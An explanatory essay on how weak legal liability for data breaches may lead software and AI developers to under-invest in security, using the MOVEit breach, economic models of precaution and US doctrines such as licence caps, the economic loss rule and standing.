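# Weak Liability for Security Breaches and Under-Investment in Safety by Software and AI Developers

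## Who pays when software is broken into

A security breach happens when someone gets into a computer system without permission, usually to steal data or stop the system working. Liability for a breach is a legal duty to pay for the losses that follow. The intruder is liable in principle, but courts can rarely reach an intruder who works anonymously and from abroad, so the losses fall on the company that wrote the software, the organisation that ran it, and the people whose details it held.

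Since about 2000, some engineers and economists have argued that the companies best able to prevent a security breach bear too little of the loss when one happens, and therefore do too little to prevent it. Critics reply that breaches already cost companies enough to make them take security seriously, or that lawsuits are a poor way to improve software. The debate now extends to companies that train AI models.

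### The four parties to a breach

MOVEit is a program that organisations use to send files to one another. Its developer, the US company Progress Software, learned on 28 May 2023 that attackers were using a flaw in it to copy personal data from customers' systems. The flaw was a "zero-day", meaning that attackers exploited it before the developer had a patch ready. The attackers were a criminal group called Clop. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Clop compromised at least 100 MOVEit customers directly and through them took data from at least 2,700 organisations, exposing more than 93 million personal records. Cohen Milstein (2025), a law firm on the claimants' side, counted more than 67 million people affected.

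One breached organisation was Maximus, a contractor that helps run government programmes and used MOVEit to share files with the agencies that hire it. The breach involved four parties: the attacker (Clop), the software developer (Progress), the breached company (Maximus, one of thousands) and the people whose data Clop took.

Attackers often gain far less than everyone else loses. In *Security Economics*, Ross Anderson (2012) gave the example of Rustock, a network of hijacked computers that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010. Rustock earned its operators about $3.5 million, while fighting spam cost about $1 billion worldwide. Anderson put the damage at a hundred dollars for each dollar the operators earned. The ratio may be different for data theft, but if it is similar, seizing everything the attackers earned would still leave most of the loss uncovered.

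The people whose data was exposed had the least say in how it was handled. A person enrolled in a government programme dealt with an agency, the agency hired Maximus, and Maximus used software from Progress. Maximus estimated that the intruders had reached the data of at least 8 to 11 million people, including Social Security numbers and health information, according to a Bloomberg Law report (Fradkin, 2023). A thief can use a Social Security number to apply for credit in someone else's name. The victim may lose money, and will probably spend hours on the telephone even if a bank refunds it. Maximus (2023) offered affected Idaho residents 24 months of free credit monitoring, fraud detection and help with restoring a stolen identity, but a Social Security number normally lasts for life.

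A breached company pays for investigators, notification letters and lawyers, and it may lose customers. Fradkin reported that Maximus expected to spend about $15 million on investigation and remediation in the third quarter of 2023 and described no material interruption to its business. The $15 million comes to between $1.40 and $1.90 per person affected.

The developer has paid less so far. Progress Software (2026) reported net MOVEit costs of $2.6 million for the six months to the end of May 2026, after insurers had paid $3.4 million, against revenue of $501 million. Losing MOVEit customers could not have directly hurt it much either, since the product brought in less than 4% of its revenue in fiscal 2023. Its costs may still grow, and the company will bear most of any increase itself because it has used all but about $1.1 million of its $15 million of insurance for the incident. It has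 set nothing aside for damages because, it says, a loss is reasonably possible but cannot yet be estimated.

### Who gets sued

People whose data has leaked usually hear about it from the breached company that held it, which makes that company the obvious one to sue. Maximus began mailing notices to Idaho residents on 28 July 2023 and was first sued on 1 August. The suit accused Maximus of negligence, although the flaw was in Progress's code. Thirteen similar cases followed, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* in Maximus's 2025 annual report.

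Progress, the developer of MOVEit, is a defendant alongside hundreds of others in a group of cases before one federal court in Massachusetts. This is unusual, as many breaches lead to lawsuits that don't name the developer. In July 2025 the judge let claims of negligence and breach of contract against Progress go ahead, according to MLex's *US judge lets negligence, contract claims advance in MOVEit data breach case* (2025). After a second round of rulings in January 2026, the court had dismissed, in whole or in part, 23 of the 33 claims in the test cases. Some breached organisations have settled. Law360's *IN RE: MOVEit Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* lists several, including Bank of America and the accounting firm EY, which together agreed to pay $2.5 million to nearly 200,000 people.

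A breached company that has paid can try to recover the money from the developer. Its insurer can do the same on the company's behalf once it has covered the loss. By mid-2026 one insurer and one customer had brought such claims against Progress in the Massachusetts litigation, and others may have negotiated in private. Still, liability that falls on the breached company affects the developer only through contracts, prices or further lawsuits.

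### Terms of the argument

An *externality* is a cost of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker. *Precaution* is anything a company spends or gives up to make harm less likely or less severe. For example, it might run an extra round of testing or leave out a feature that would be hard to secure.

Suppose a developer could pay $1 million for a thorough code review that would reduce the expected losses from break-ins by $5 million. The developer would get only $400,000 of that saving, and the other $4.6 million would go to its customers and the people whose data those customers hold. The review would be worth its price to everyone taken together, but it would leave the developer $600,000 worse off. Declining it would be *under-investment*, which means spending less on precaution than would pay for itself once everyone's losses are counted.

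A company that bears only a small part of the harm may still take the right precaution. If the developer's own saving were $1.2 million, it would buy the review out of self-interest, even though more than three quarters of the benefit went to others. A breach also does not prove under-investment, because some breaches would cost more to prevent than they do in damage. For example, a review that cost $6 million and saved $5 million would be a waste regardless of who paid for it.

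Lawyers distinguish kinds of liability by what a claimant has to show. Under *negligence*, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a court would have to decide whether a careful developer would have bought the review. Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm it caused whether or not it took care, so the review matters only because it makes harm less likely. *Product liability* is a maker's liability for harm caused by a defect in its product, so it is aimed at the developer rather than the company running the program.

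Few people would hire a lawyer over the loss of an afternoon or a few hundred dollars. A *class action* combines many such claims in one lawsuit, which usually ends in a settlement that a court must approve. Even a large settlement can be small per person. *Conduent $80M Data Breach Settlement Not Yet Approved* (Levine, 2026) describes a proposed settlement that covers about 62 million people, an average of about $1.29 each. It was still awaiting a judge's approval in October 2026.

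### The claim in four links

With these terms, the case for stronger liability is a chain:

1. What companies pay in liability after a breach is small compared with the harm.
2. Companies choose their precautions according to what they themselves expect to pay.
3. They therefore spend too little on security.
4. Larger liability would make them spend more, and spend it well.

Each link can fail separately. The first depends on the size of the harm, which is hard to observe. A payment of a dollar per person is small if the average victim lost fifty dollars, but fair if most of the stolen records were never used. The second could fail because managers misjudge rare events, or because they care about their reputation beyond its effect on profit. The third does not follow from the first two alone, because a company's own losses from a breach, such as the $15 million at Maximus, may justify most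 of the precautions worth taking, as in the case of the developer that saved $1.2 million. The fourth is a prediction about behaviour, and managers worried about liability might spend money on lawyers, insurance and paperwork rather than safety.

The chain also applies twice in a case like MOVEit, once to Maximus, which bought the software, and once to Progress, which developed it. In theory, Maximus could refuse to buy insecure software or pay more for a better program. Its own liability would then give Progress a reason to make its software more secure, without any lawsuit against Progress. Much of the early writing on the subject tried to explain why this does not happen.

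### Where the claim came from

The idea grew out of differences in cash machine fraud between countries. *Why Information Security is Hard*, which Ross Anderson presented in December 2001, compared how countries handled disputed withdrawals. In the United States the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and fraud spread, while US banks suffered much less fraud.

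US banks also spent less on security than the European ones. Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, later recalled that this had bothered him for years, until the economist Hal Varian suggested in May 2000 that it was a case of moral hazard, in which people are careless because someone else protects them from the consequences. The comparison supports the last part of the fourth link, that liable companies spend their money well, but not the idea that they spend more. It also compares whole banking systems, which differed in more than the burden of proof.

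Varian gave a clearer example of an externality in a June 2000 newspaper column on attacks that flood a website with traffic from thousands of hijacked computers. As Anderson retold it, a computer owner might pay $100 for software to protect the machine, but probably wouldn't pay even $1 to stop it from being used against Amazon or Microsoft. Varian proposed that the operators of the networks the traffic came from should bear the cost, since they could put pressure on their users.

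Anderson gave two explanations for poor security in the software market, neither of which assumes laziness or bad intent. The first is that developers race to release early. A program becomes more valuable as more people use it, and customers find it hard to switch, so the first developer to arrive may take the whole market. "We'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is then a rational policy. The second is that buyers cannot see how secure a program is. Anderson used the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, which sellers can tell apart and buyers cannot. Buyers begin by offering the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, buyers notice, and the price falls to $1,000 with only bad cars left for sale. A developer that spends heavily on security is in the same position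 as the owner of a good car. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* reproduces a later passage in which Anderson and Moore add that software can be worse than the used-car market, because sometimes the seller does not know how secure its program is either.

Bruce Schneier, an American writer on security, argued for holding developers liable for insecure software. He made the case in a 2004 magazine essay, reposted on Schneier on Security as *Computer Security and Liability*, and at more length in *Information Security and Externalities* on the same site. Developers weigh the cost of making software secure against what insecure software costs them, but leave out what their customers spend coping with it. If users could sue over defects, he argued, developers would take those costs into account. He wanted liability divided among the parties, with developers bearing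 only part of it.

Schneier's list of those parties consists of the developer, the author of the attack tool, the attacker who used it, and the owner of the network. It omits the people whose data the network held, and he wrote that the network's owner bore the whole cost. That fits an attack that shuts down a company's computers, but it fits MOVEit badly, because a good part of the harm there reached people outside the company through Maximus. He also conceded in 2004 that developers would pass their liability costs on to users, who might end up paying no less than they already did. In that case, there would have been no under-investment in the sense defined above.

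Anderson was more guarded about remedies, which he expected to be "subtle and partial". He thought that businesses and governments would create two new perverse incentives for each one that regulators removed. Anderson and Moore doubted that a company like Microsoft could buy insurance if the law moved software risks onto developers, but they also thought that letting developers shed most of those risks was far from the best arrangement for society. By 2012 Anderson was arguing that governments should put more effort into arresting the criminals, because a small number of gangs ran many of the scams.

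### From software developers to AI developers

An AI developer, the company that trains a model, is often in the position Progress was in. Another company, the deployer, builds the model into a service or puts it to use, and the people harmed when something goes wrong may have no contract with either company. Buyers can judge a model's safety no better than a program's security, and the developers are racing one another. In 2026, break-ins by AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, made the comparison more literal.

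With AI, the question of who pays extends from security to safety. *Security* is resistance to deliberate attack, while *safety* is the avoidance of harm from any cause, including accidents and a system's own behaviour. In the MOVEit case, a criminal group caused the harm by exploiting the developer's mistake. When an AI system does damage that nobody intended, there may be no criminal to blame, and the AI developer and the deployer may be the only parties a victim could sue.

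## Economic models of liability and security spending

Economists analyse a breach much as they analyse a car crash. A company spends *x* on precaution, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of a breach, and it loses *L* if a breach happens anyway. Its expected cost is *x + p(x)L*, and the model assumes that it chooses the *x* that minimises this total. It keeps spending as long as another dollar of precaution cuts its expected loss by more than a dollar.

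*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) gives the standard version of the model, in which liability determines the share of the harm that a company bears. A company that bears all the harm it causes will choose the level of precaution that is best for everyone, but one that bears a tenth of it will usually spend too little.

### A worked example

Suppose a company holds data on 10 million people, and a breach would cost them an average of $30 each, for a total of $300 million. The chance of a breach is 10% a year, and the company could reduce that to 4% by spending $5 million a year. This would reduce the expected harm by $18 million a year (6% of $300 million), more than three times the cost of the precaution.

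If a breach would cost the company itself $35 million, including settlements, legal fees and cleanup, the same six-point reduction in risk is worth only $2.1 million to it. The company therefore under-invests by declining the $5 million precaution. It would buy the precaution only if a breach cost it more than about $83 million ($5 million divided by 0.06). That is more than double what a breach costs it now but far less than the $300 million of harm, so in this example liability doesn't have to cover all the harm to produce the right decision.

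Whether weak liability causes under-investment depends on the price of the precaution as well as the size of the liability. If the precaution cost $1.5 million, the company would buy it even under weak liability, so a stricter law would not change its decision. If it cost $20 million, it would not be worth buying. In this example, weak liability causes under-investment only in precautions priced between $2.1 million and $18 million.

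AI tools could bring the cost of some precautions below the lower figure by making flaws cheaper to find and fix. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026) point out in *Merchants of vulnerabilities* that AI can speed up the drafting of patches but also add to the work of checking and sorting reports of flaws. The saving may therefore be smaller than it looks. Attackers can use the same tools, which would raise the 10%.

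### Negligence and strict liability

The American judge Learned Hand set out a similar test for negligence in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while nobody was aboard. Under the Hand formula, a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution when *B < PL*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the loss. For a precaution that only reduces the risk, *P* should be the drop in probability. Suppose a company could spend $5 million to cut the chance of a $300 million loss from 10% to 4%. The precaution would prevent $18 million of expected harm, so the company would be negligent if it refused. Using the whole 10% would give $30 million, and a company could then be found negligent for refusing to spend $25 million to prevent $18 million of expected harm.

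Shavell shows that negligence and strict liability lead to the same level of care in the simplest case, where courts set damages equal to the harm and make no mistakes. The company buys the precaution under both rules. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $30 million a year without the precaution and $17 million with it ($5 million for the precaution and $12 million for the breaches that still happen). Under negligence, it expects to pay $30 million without the precaution and $5 million with it, because a careful company owes no damages.

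Under strict liability, a court needs to know only the size of the harm, while under negligence it must also determine what reasonable care would have been and what the company did. Some kinds of care are hard to observe, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror (Shavell's example) or, in software, perhaps how closely an engineer reads a colleague's code. A court cannot easily include such care in a negligence standard, but a strictly liable company still has a reason to take the right amount of it.

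Strict liability and negligence also differ in how they affect the amount of risky activity. The $12 million that a careful company still owes under strict liability comes to $1.20 a year for each person whose data it holds. If the harm from a breach grows in proportion to the number of records, the company gains by deleting any record worth less than $1.20 a year to it. Under negligence, it owes nothing for the breaches that still occur, so it doesn't have this reason to hold less data.

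### Companies that do not pay in full

A company pays nothing if nobody sues it. Shavell gives an example in which an accident causing a loss of 100 is certain to happen without a precaution that costs 1, and has a 1% chance of happening with it. Suing would cost the victim 200, so no victim sues, nobody takes the precaution, and the loss is 100. If victims were willing to sue, the total expected cost, including their legal fees, would be only 4. Class actions reduce this problem.

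Lawsuits can also be wasteful, because a victim deciding whether to sue has no reason to consider whether the case will make anyone more careful. Shavell suggests that much American litigation over car accidents may have little effect on safety, since drivers already have good reasons to avoid a crash. Similarly, if a company would have taken a precaution anyway, the money spent on lawyers doesn't prevent any more harm.

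Suppose the company is strictly liable for the full $300 million but pays after only one breach in four, because victims don't sue or cannot trace their losses to it. A breach then costs it $75 million on average, and the precaution saves it only $4.5 million a year, so the company doesn't take it. The standard remedy is to set damages at the harm divided by the chance of having to pay, which here comes to $1.2 billion in each successful case. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) use this reasoning in *Punitive Damages* to argue that courts should ordinarily award more than the harm only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. A company that is sure to be sued and to lose should pay only the $300 million.

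Larger damages have no effect on a company that cannot pay them. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that a party treats any liability greater than its assets as if it equaled its assets. If the company in the example has assets of $60 million, it loses $60 million whether the judgment is $300 million or $1.2 billion. Under strict liability, the precaution then saves it $3.6 million a year, which is less than the precaution costs, so the company declines to take it.

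| Situation | Company's average loss per breach | Yearly saving from the precaution | Buys it for $5m? | Buys it for $1.5m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak liability | $35m | $2.1m | No | Yes |
| Strict liability, assets of $60m | $60m | $3.6m | No | Yes |
| Strict liability, pays after one breach in four | $75m | $4.5m | No | Yes |
| Strict liability, always pays in full | $300m | $18m | Yes | Yes |

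Shavell found that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability. A careless company with $60 million in assets expects to lose 10% of them, or $6 million a year. Under negligence it can avoid that loss entirely by spending $5 million on the precaution, so it does. In this example, negligence gives companies with more than $50 million in assets enough reason to take the precaution, while strict liability does so only above about $83 million. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, dispute that the problem is usually milder under negligence. They also argue that insolvency and victims' reluctance to sue affect prevention differently, although earlier writers had treated them alike.

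One response is to let companies take part in a risky activity only if they have enough assets or insurance. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) found that an asset requirement can keep out small companies whose work would do more good than harm. He also found that compulsory insurance tends to improve companies' precautions if insurers can observe them, but weaken them otherwise.

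### The Gordon–Loeb model

The company in the example faces a single all-or-nothing purchase, but most security budgets can grow a little at a time. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published a model of how large the budget should be. The chance of a breach is *v* if the company spends nothing, and spending *z* reduces it to *S(z, v)*. If a breach causes a loss of *L*, the company chooses *z* to maximise [*v* − *S(z, v)*]*L* − *z*, the expected loss it avoids minus what it spends. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and that no finite budget eliminates it.

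For two broad families of *S*, they proved that the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss *vL*. In one of these families, *S* = *v*e^(−*kz*), where *k* is how effective the spending is. If any spending is worthwhile, the best budget is ln(*kvL*)/*k*. As a share of the expected loss, that is (ln *u*)/*u*, where *u* = *kvL*, and it reaches its maximum of 1/e when *u* = e. The share is low both when security spending is very effective, because a small budget is enough, and when it is very ineffective, because a large one would be wasted.

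The 37% limit depends on the shape of *S*. With $35 million at stake and a 10% chance of a breach, the company's expected loss is $3.5 million, so the limit is about $1.3 million. The $1.5 million precaution exceeds that limit but is still worth buying, because it cuts the risk in one large step. In 2006 Jan Willemson constructed a case that met Gordon and Loeb's general assumptions and justified spending up to half of the expected loss.

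Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, added externalities to the model in 2015. Counting losses to other people raises the limit on the best budget by up to 37 cents for each dollar that others expect to lose. In the example, counting the full $300 million raises the limit from $1.3 million to about $11 million. Both figures are upper limits, and the best budget may be well below them, so the difference between them is not an estimate of under-investment. In the family of functions above, the best budget grows only with the logarithm of the loss, so a company that bore nine times the loss would not spend nine times as much.

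### Buyers who cannot judge security

Even without liability, developers would have a reason to invest in security if customers were willing to pay more for safer programs. Beard, Ford and colleagues illustrate this in *Tort Liability for Software Developers* with a product that costs $10 to make. Without any care, it has a 10% chance of causing a $100 loss, so its full price to the buyer, including the expected loss, is $20. Spending $3 on care cuts the chance to 3%. The product then sells for $13, but its full price is only $16, so a buyer who knows the risks will choose it.

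A buyer who cannot tell the two products apart will choose the one that sells for $10. In Shavell's version of the model, customers who know only the average risk of all products will not pay any one company extra for being careful, so without liability no company takes any care. This is the used-car problem that Anderson applied to software. Liability solves it in the model because a careless company has to pay for the losses its customers could not foresee.

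Even a buyer that could measure a program's security perfectly would pay only to reduce its own share of the risk. Better information would therefore not be enough in a case like MOVEit, where much of the loss fell on people other than the buyers. Labels or ratings for secure software would help more where the buyer is also the victim.

### The least-cost avoider

The law still has to decide which company should be liable. A common answer in economics is the *least-cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Shavell traces the idea to early studies of accidents, including Guido Calabresi's from 1970.

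*Cybersecurity and the Least Cost Avoider* (Rosenzweig, 2013) explains the least-cost-avoider principle with a railway whose engines throw sparks onto hayfields. Equipment to stop the sparks would cost $100,000, while a farmer could avoid the fires by giving up $5,000 worth of hay. A single farmer should therefore take the precaution, but if there are more than 20 farmers, the railway can prevent the fires more cheaply. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that who was liable wouldn't matter if bargaining were free, since the parties would agree on the cheaper solution, but 10 million people with $30 at stake each cannot bargain with a software developer.

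Rosenzweig thinks the least-cost avoiders, the parties who could prevent the harm most cheaply, are probably developers and internet service providers. He suspects that fixing code would cost less than the estimated $100 billion a year that the US economy loses to cybercrime and espionage. This comparison overstates the benefit of fixing code, which would prevent only part of that loss. He accepts that the answer depends on evidence and that liability could delay new software.

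The idea also assumes that one party can prevent the harm alone, but often both the developer and the customer can reduce the risk. Beard and colleagues give an example in which an accident costs $100 and has a 15% chance of happening if nobody takes care. Care costs the injurer $3 and the victim $2. The chance falls to 10% if only the injurer takes care, 12% if only the victim does, and 6% if both do. The total expected cost is lowest, at $11, when both take care. Strict liability gives $13, since the victim is fully compensated and has no reason to spend the $2. Negligence gives $11, as does strict liability with a defence of *contributory negligence*, under which careless victims bear their own losses.

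### Users who do not install patches

A software developer can release a patch, but it protects customers only once it is installed, and installing it takes time. Beard and colleagues therefore distinguish between *intrinsic* software, which is built into a product such as a car's brakes, and *extrinsic* software, which people install and maintain themselves, such as a web browser. They consider strict liability or negligence suitable for intrinsic software, because passengers and patients can do nothing to secure it. For extrinsic software, they reject strict liability unless it includes a defence of contributory negligence.

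People whose data a company holds are in the same position as those passengers, but the company can install patches and decide how much data to keep. Beard and colleagues' general principle is that everyone who can economically control the risk should bear some liability. Applied here, it would make both the developer and the breached company liable and leave the people whose data was stolen with none of the loss.

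Terrence August and Tunay Tunca modelled a software market in which an unpatched computer can spread an attack to others. They compared three policies, under which a developer would compensate users for losses from zero-day attacks, share their costs of installing patches, or meet a minimum security standard. August's summary, *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, reports that making developers pay for losses mostly leaves society worse off. Developers sometimes invest more in security, but they also raise prices to reduce the number of users they might have to compensate. August recommends standards where the risk of zero-day attacks is low and shared patching costs where it is high. A developer could share those costs by, for example, giving a discount to customers who agree to install patches promptly.

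Higher prices and fewer users are drawbacks of liability in August and Tunca's model, but they can be an advantage in Shavell's, because a price that includes the expected harm discourages people from using a product that does more harm than good. The difference depends partly on who bears the losses. Some reduction in use may be desirable if the losses fall on outsiders, but if users know the risk and bear the losses themselves, a high price that drives them away makes them worse off. Competition also matters because, as Beard and colleagues note, a company with market power may raise its price by more than its liability costs and drive away too many customers.

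### Too much repair and too little prevention

Lam (2016), in *Attack-Prevention and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity*, found a problem with full liability even when courts work perfectly. In Lam's model, a developer can spend money on making attacks less likely to succeed and on searching for flaws after release, hoping to find them before attackers do. When the developer finds a flaw, it tells its users, and those with enough expertise install a patch if the loss they expect to avoid outweighs the trouble of installing it.

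Under full liability, the developer pays for all the damage but not for the time users spend installing patches. Finding flaws after release therefore costs the developer less than it costs society, and the developer spends too much on it. Because this spending is a substitute for preventing attacks in the first place, the developer also spends too little on prevention. The outcome is much like the ship-early policy that Anderson described, even though the developer is fully liable.

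Lam's solution combines a minimum standard for attack prevention with partial liability for damage. A regulator can test a program against known attacks before release, but it cannot easily tell how hard a developer is looking for unknown flaws, so liability has to encourage that search. The best share of the damage for the developer to bear is one minus the ratio of the average cost of patching, among users who patch, to the expected loss that patching saves each of them. If patching costs those users $10 on average and saves each an expected $20, the developer should bear half the damage. In Lam's model, the share is also one-half whenever patching costs are spread evenly across users.

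The size of the problem depends on how much trouble patching is. Lam finds that full liability alone gives the best result when there are no patching costs, so automatic updates strengthen the case for it. The finding also gives little support to weak liability, since a developer that bears only a small part of the damage may spend too little on both activities. The model includes only a developer and its users, so it does not cover a breached company that holds other people's data.

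### Open-source software

Much software is open source, meaning that anyone may read, change and share its code, and many of its developers are unpaid. Barnes (2004) warned in *Deworming the Internet* that ordinary tort liability could crush open-source software. A volunteer who gives a program away can't raise its price to cover liability and may have few assets to pay damages, so the sensible response may be to stop publishing. Barnes thought losing open-source software would be especially harmful because free programs could put pressure on the dominant developers, whose lack of competition he considered part of the problem.

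Barnes did not think the market alone would solve the problem. He wanted the law to set minimum quality standards and require developers to pay bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws). Once better software was available, he would also have made users liable for continuing to run programs vulnerable to worms. His objection does not rule out liability for commercial developers, since a law could exempt volunteers. The law would still have to specify what happens when a company builds a free program into a product it sells.

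Developers may have their own reasons to offer bounties. In the model by Gal-Or and colleagues, a developer sets rewards while friendly and malicious hackers race to find the same flaws. Under certain conditions, the rewards increase the developer's profit because friendly hackers find more of the serious flaws first. Bounties can also make it profitable to release the program earlier. Gal-Or and colleagues therefore recommend using bounties to supplement testing before release, and warn against replacing testing with them.

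### Whether there is a market failure

None of these models shows that companies actually spend too little. In *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?*, Dourado (2012) argues that a market failure is a beneficial trade that does not happen, so people cannot observe it directly and can at best infer it. An externality alone does not justify that inference. In the worked example, the company buys the $1.5 million precaution even though most of the benefit goes to other people.

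Dourado's evidence comes mainly from companies that run critical infrastructure, such as banks. He cites surveys in which executives called security a priority and 63% of financial firms reported a larger security budget than the year before. He also cites Kevin Soo Hoo's 2000 estimate that the last dollar spent on security earned less than the last dollar spent on other technology. The surveys are weak evidence because a growing budget can still be too small, and Dourado accepts that spending figures alone cannot show whether a company spends the right amount. Soo Hoo's comparison is more relevant, but a low return to the company doesn't imply a low return to everyone else.

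Hahn and Layne-Farrar's *The Law and Economics of Software Security* (2006), which Microsoft helped to fund, similarly found that businesses using software may already have fairly strong incentives to take reasonable precautions. It recommended collecting better data before intervening broadly. Both arguments are most convincing when a company is protecting its own money and equipment, and less so when it holds data whose theft would mainly hurt someone else.

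Economic theory does not settle whether developers release software with too many bugs or too few. Gal-Or and colleagues describe a 2006 model by Ashish Arora and others in which a monopolist releases software later, and with fewer bugs, than is best for society. Customers in that model would rather get the program sooner and patch it later.

Dourado asks people who believe that companies under-invest to name precautions that are worth their cost but that companies neglect. If nobody can identify them, he argues, a regulator cannot sensibly require them. Supporters of liability can answer that a company facing larger losses would have more reason to identify them. Either way, the amount of under-investment depends on how many real precautions cost more than they save the company but less than they save everyone, which is the range between the two prices in the worked example.

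## What the law makes software developers pay

The company in the worked example under-invested because it expected a breach to cost it $35 million, while the harm came to $300 million. Legal rules account for much of that gap. In the United States, a claimant must overcome the developer's licence terms, a rule against suing over purely financial loss, doubts about whether software is a product, a requirement to show a concrete injury, and the difficulty of tracing a loss to one breach. Some of these barriers also protect the breached company. The European Union has lowered several of them for software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, but it has done much less for people whose data is stolen.

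### Licence terms

A customer's first obstacle to recovering losses from a developer is the contract it accepted. In a typical business licence, the developer promises little about quality, excludes liability for indirect losses such as lost sales, and caps its liability for other losses, often at a year's fees. American commercial law generally lets two businesses agree to these terms.

The Supreme Court of Washington State enforced a software licence's cap on damages in *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000). Mortenson, a building contractor, prepared a bid with Timberline's program, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug and had given some other customers a corrected version. The court still held Mortenson to the licence, which limited damages to the price of the program.

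Developers accept some liability by contract. CrowdStrike, a US company whose Falcon program protects computers against intruders, generally agrees to cover customers if someone sues them because its products infringe a patent or other intellectual property. It also gives some customers a limited warranty against the costs of a breach, and has insurance against claims on that warranty. According to CrowdStrike's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026), none of these promises has cost it a material amount. Buyers with enough bargaining power could presumably get better security terms too, but most buyers take the standard contract.

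Many states refuse to enforce a liability cap when the developer was grossly negligent or committed fraud. A cap also binds only the customer that agreed to it. People whose data Maximus held never accepted Progress's licence for MOVEit, so the licence terms would not normally limit their claims, but the terms could limit what Maximus recovers from Progress. Licence terms therefore protect the developer mainly by stopping the breached company from recovering its losses from the developer.

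Breached companies' own contracts often require consumers to take disputes to private arbitration, one person at a time, and courts have generally enforced such clauses under federal law since *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). A consumer who lost $30 is unlikely to file a claim alone. These clauses give less protection to a contractor like Maximus, which may have no contract with the people whose records it handles.

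### Losses that are only financial

Someone without a contract can sue for negligence, but the *economic loss rule* often bars claims for financial loss without physical injury or property damage. If a careless lorry driver damages a bridge, the owner can claim for repairs, but nearby shops usually cannot claim for the customers they lose while the bridge is closed. Judges worry that such claims would have no natural limit. Where the two sides have a contract, judges also prefer to rely on its terms to settle who bears the loss.

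The rule has some economic basis. William Bishop argued in 1982 that many financial losses are transfers, because customers who avoid the closed bridge spend their money at other shops. Making the driver pay for every lost sale would then overstate the harm to society. This argument fits some software failures. When a failure forces an airline to cancel flights, some of the revenue it loses goes to its rivals. The argument fits data theft less well, because nobody gains the hours that victims spend repairing their credit.

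Software failures and data leaks rarely injure anyone physically, so the economic loss rule can protect both the developer and the breached company. That protection varies by state. In 2009 a federal appeals court rejected banks' negligence claim against the retailer TJX over stolen card numbers because the banks' losses were purely financial. In 2013 another appeals court, applying New Jersey law, allowed a similar claim against the payment processor Heartland because it knew which banks would suffer if it was careless, and those banks might have had no other remedy.

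Pennsylvania's highest court went further in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), a case about the data of 62,000 current and former employees of a medical centre. It held that an employer that requires staff to hand over sensitive information must take reasonable care to protect it, and that staff can sue for financial loss if the employer fails to do so. That reasoning applies most directly to the organisation that collected the data. A developer like Progress may never have held the data, so a claimant must also argue that the developer owed a duty of care to strangers.

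### Whether software is a product

Under product liability, some claimants would not have to prove carelessness, but US courts developed the doctrine for physical goods. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law often guide judges, defined a product in 1998 as tangible property, but allowed for other things that companies distribute in a similar way. Code inside a car raises little difficulty because the car is a product, but courts have disagreed about software supplied by itself.

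In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim over a formula that New Jersey judges used to help decide whom to release before trial, because it considered the formula information rather than a product. In 2023, the federal judge in California overseeing a large group of lawsuits against social media companies considered each disputed feature separately, asking whether it was enough like a physical product.

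Establishing that software is a product would help few victims of data theft. Product liability in most states covers only injury and damage to property other than the product itself, so even if a court called MOVEit a product, the leak of a person's Social Security number would still not be a covered loss. This limit mainly protects developers, because a breached company that only stores records has usually not sold the claimant a product.

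### Standing

To sue in federal court, a claimant must have *standing*, which requires a concrete injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), US citizens and organisations challenged a surveillance law because they thought the government would probably intercept their international communications. The Supreme Court found this harm too speculative, because future harm must be "certainly impending". It also held that the claimants could not create standing by spending money to guard against a harm that might never happen.

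*Data Breach Litigation Involving Consumer Class Actions* (Dale and Munkittrick 2016) explains that courts applied both parts of *Clapper* to data breaches, although the case was not about one. Most trial courts dismissed cases in which claimants could show only a higher risk of identity theft, and many refused to count the cost of credit monitoring as an injury. In one case, hackers entered a healthcare provider's network, and someone then tried to use a Texas patient's card. She received a fraud alert and declined the purchase, so the court found no injury and her claim failed.

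Appeals courts disagreed about whether people could sue over the risk of future fraud. In 2011 one court rejected a claim against the payroll company Ceridian, where a hacker might have reached the records of about 27,000 people, because any harm depended on the hacker having read and copied the data, intending to misuse it, and being able to do so. In 2015 another court allowed customers of the retailer Neiman Marcus to sue because thieves had deliberately taken their card numbers. The court also found it "telling" that Neiman Marcus had offered free credit monitoring. Part of the disagreement came from differences in the facts, since the hacker at Ceridian might have taken nothing.

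The Supreme Court returned to the issue in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly marked 8,185 people's files as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. It had sent 1,853 of those files to other businesses during the period in dispute. The Court held, by five votes to four, that only the people in those 1,853 files had standing to claim damages over the false alerts. The risk that TransUnion would send out the other 6,332 files was not enough. Each member of a class action must therefore have standing in order to recover damages, which is a problem for a class of millions in which only some people have suffered fraud.

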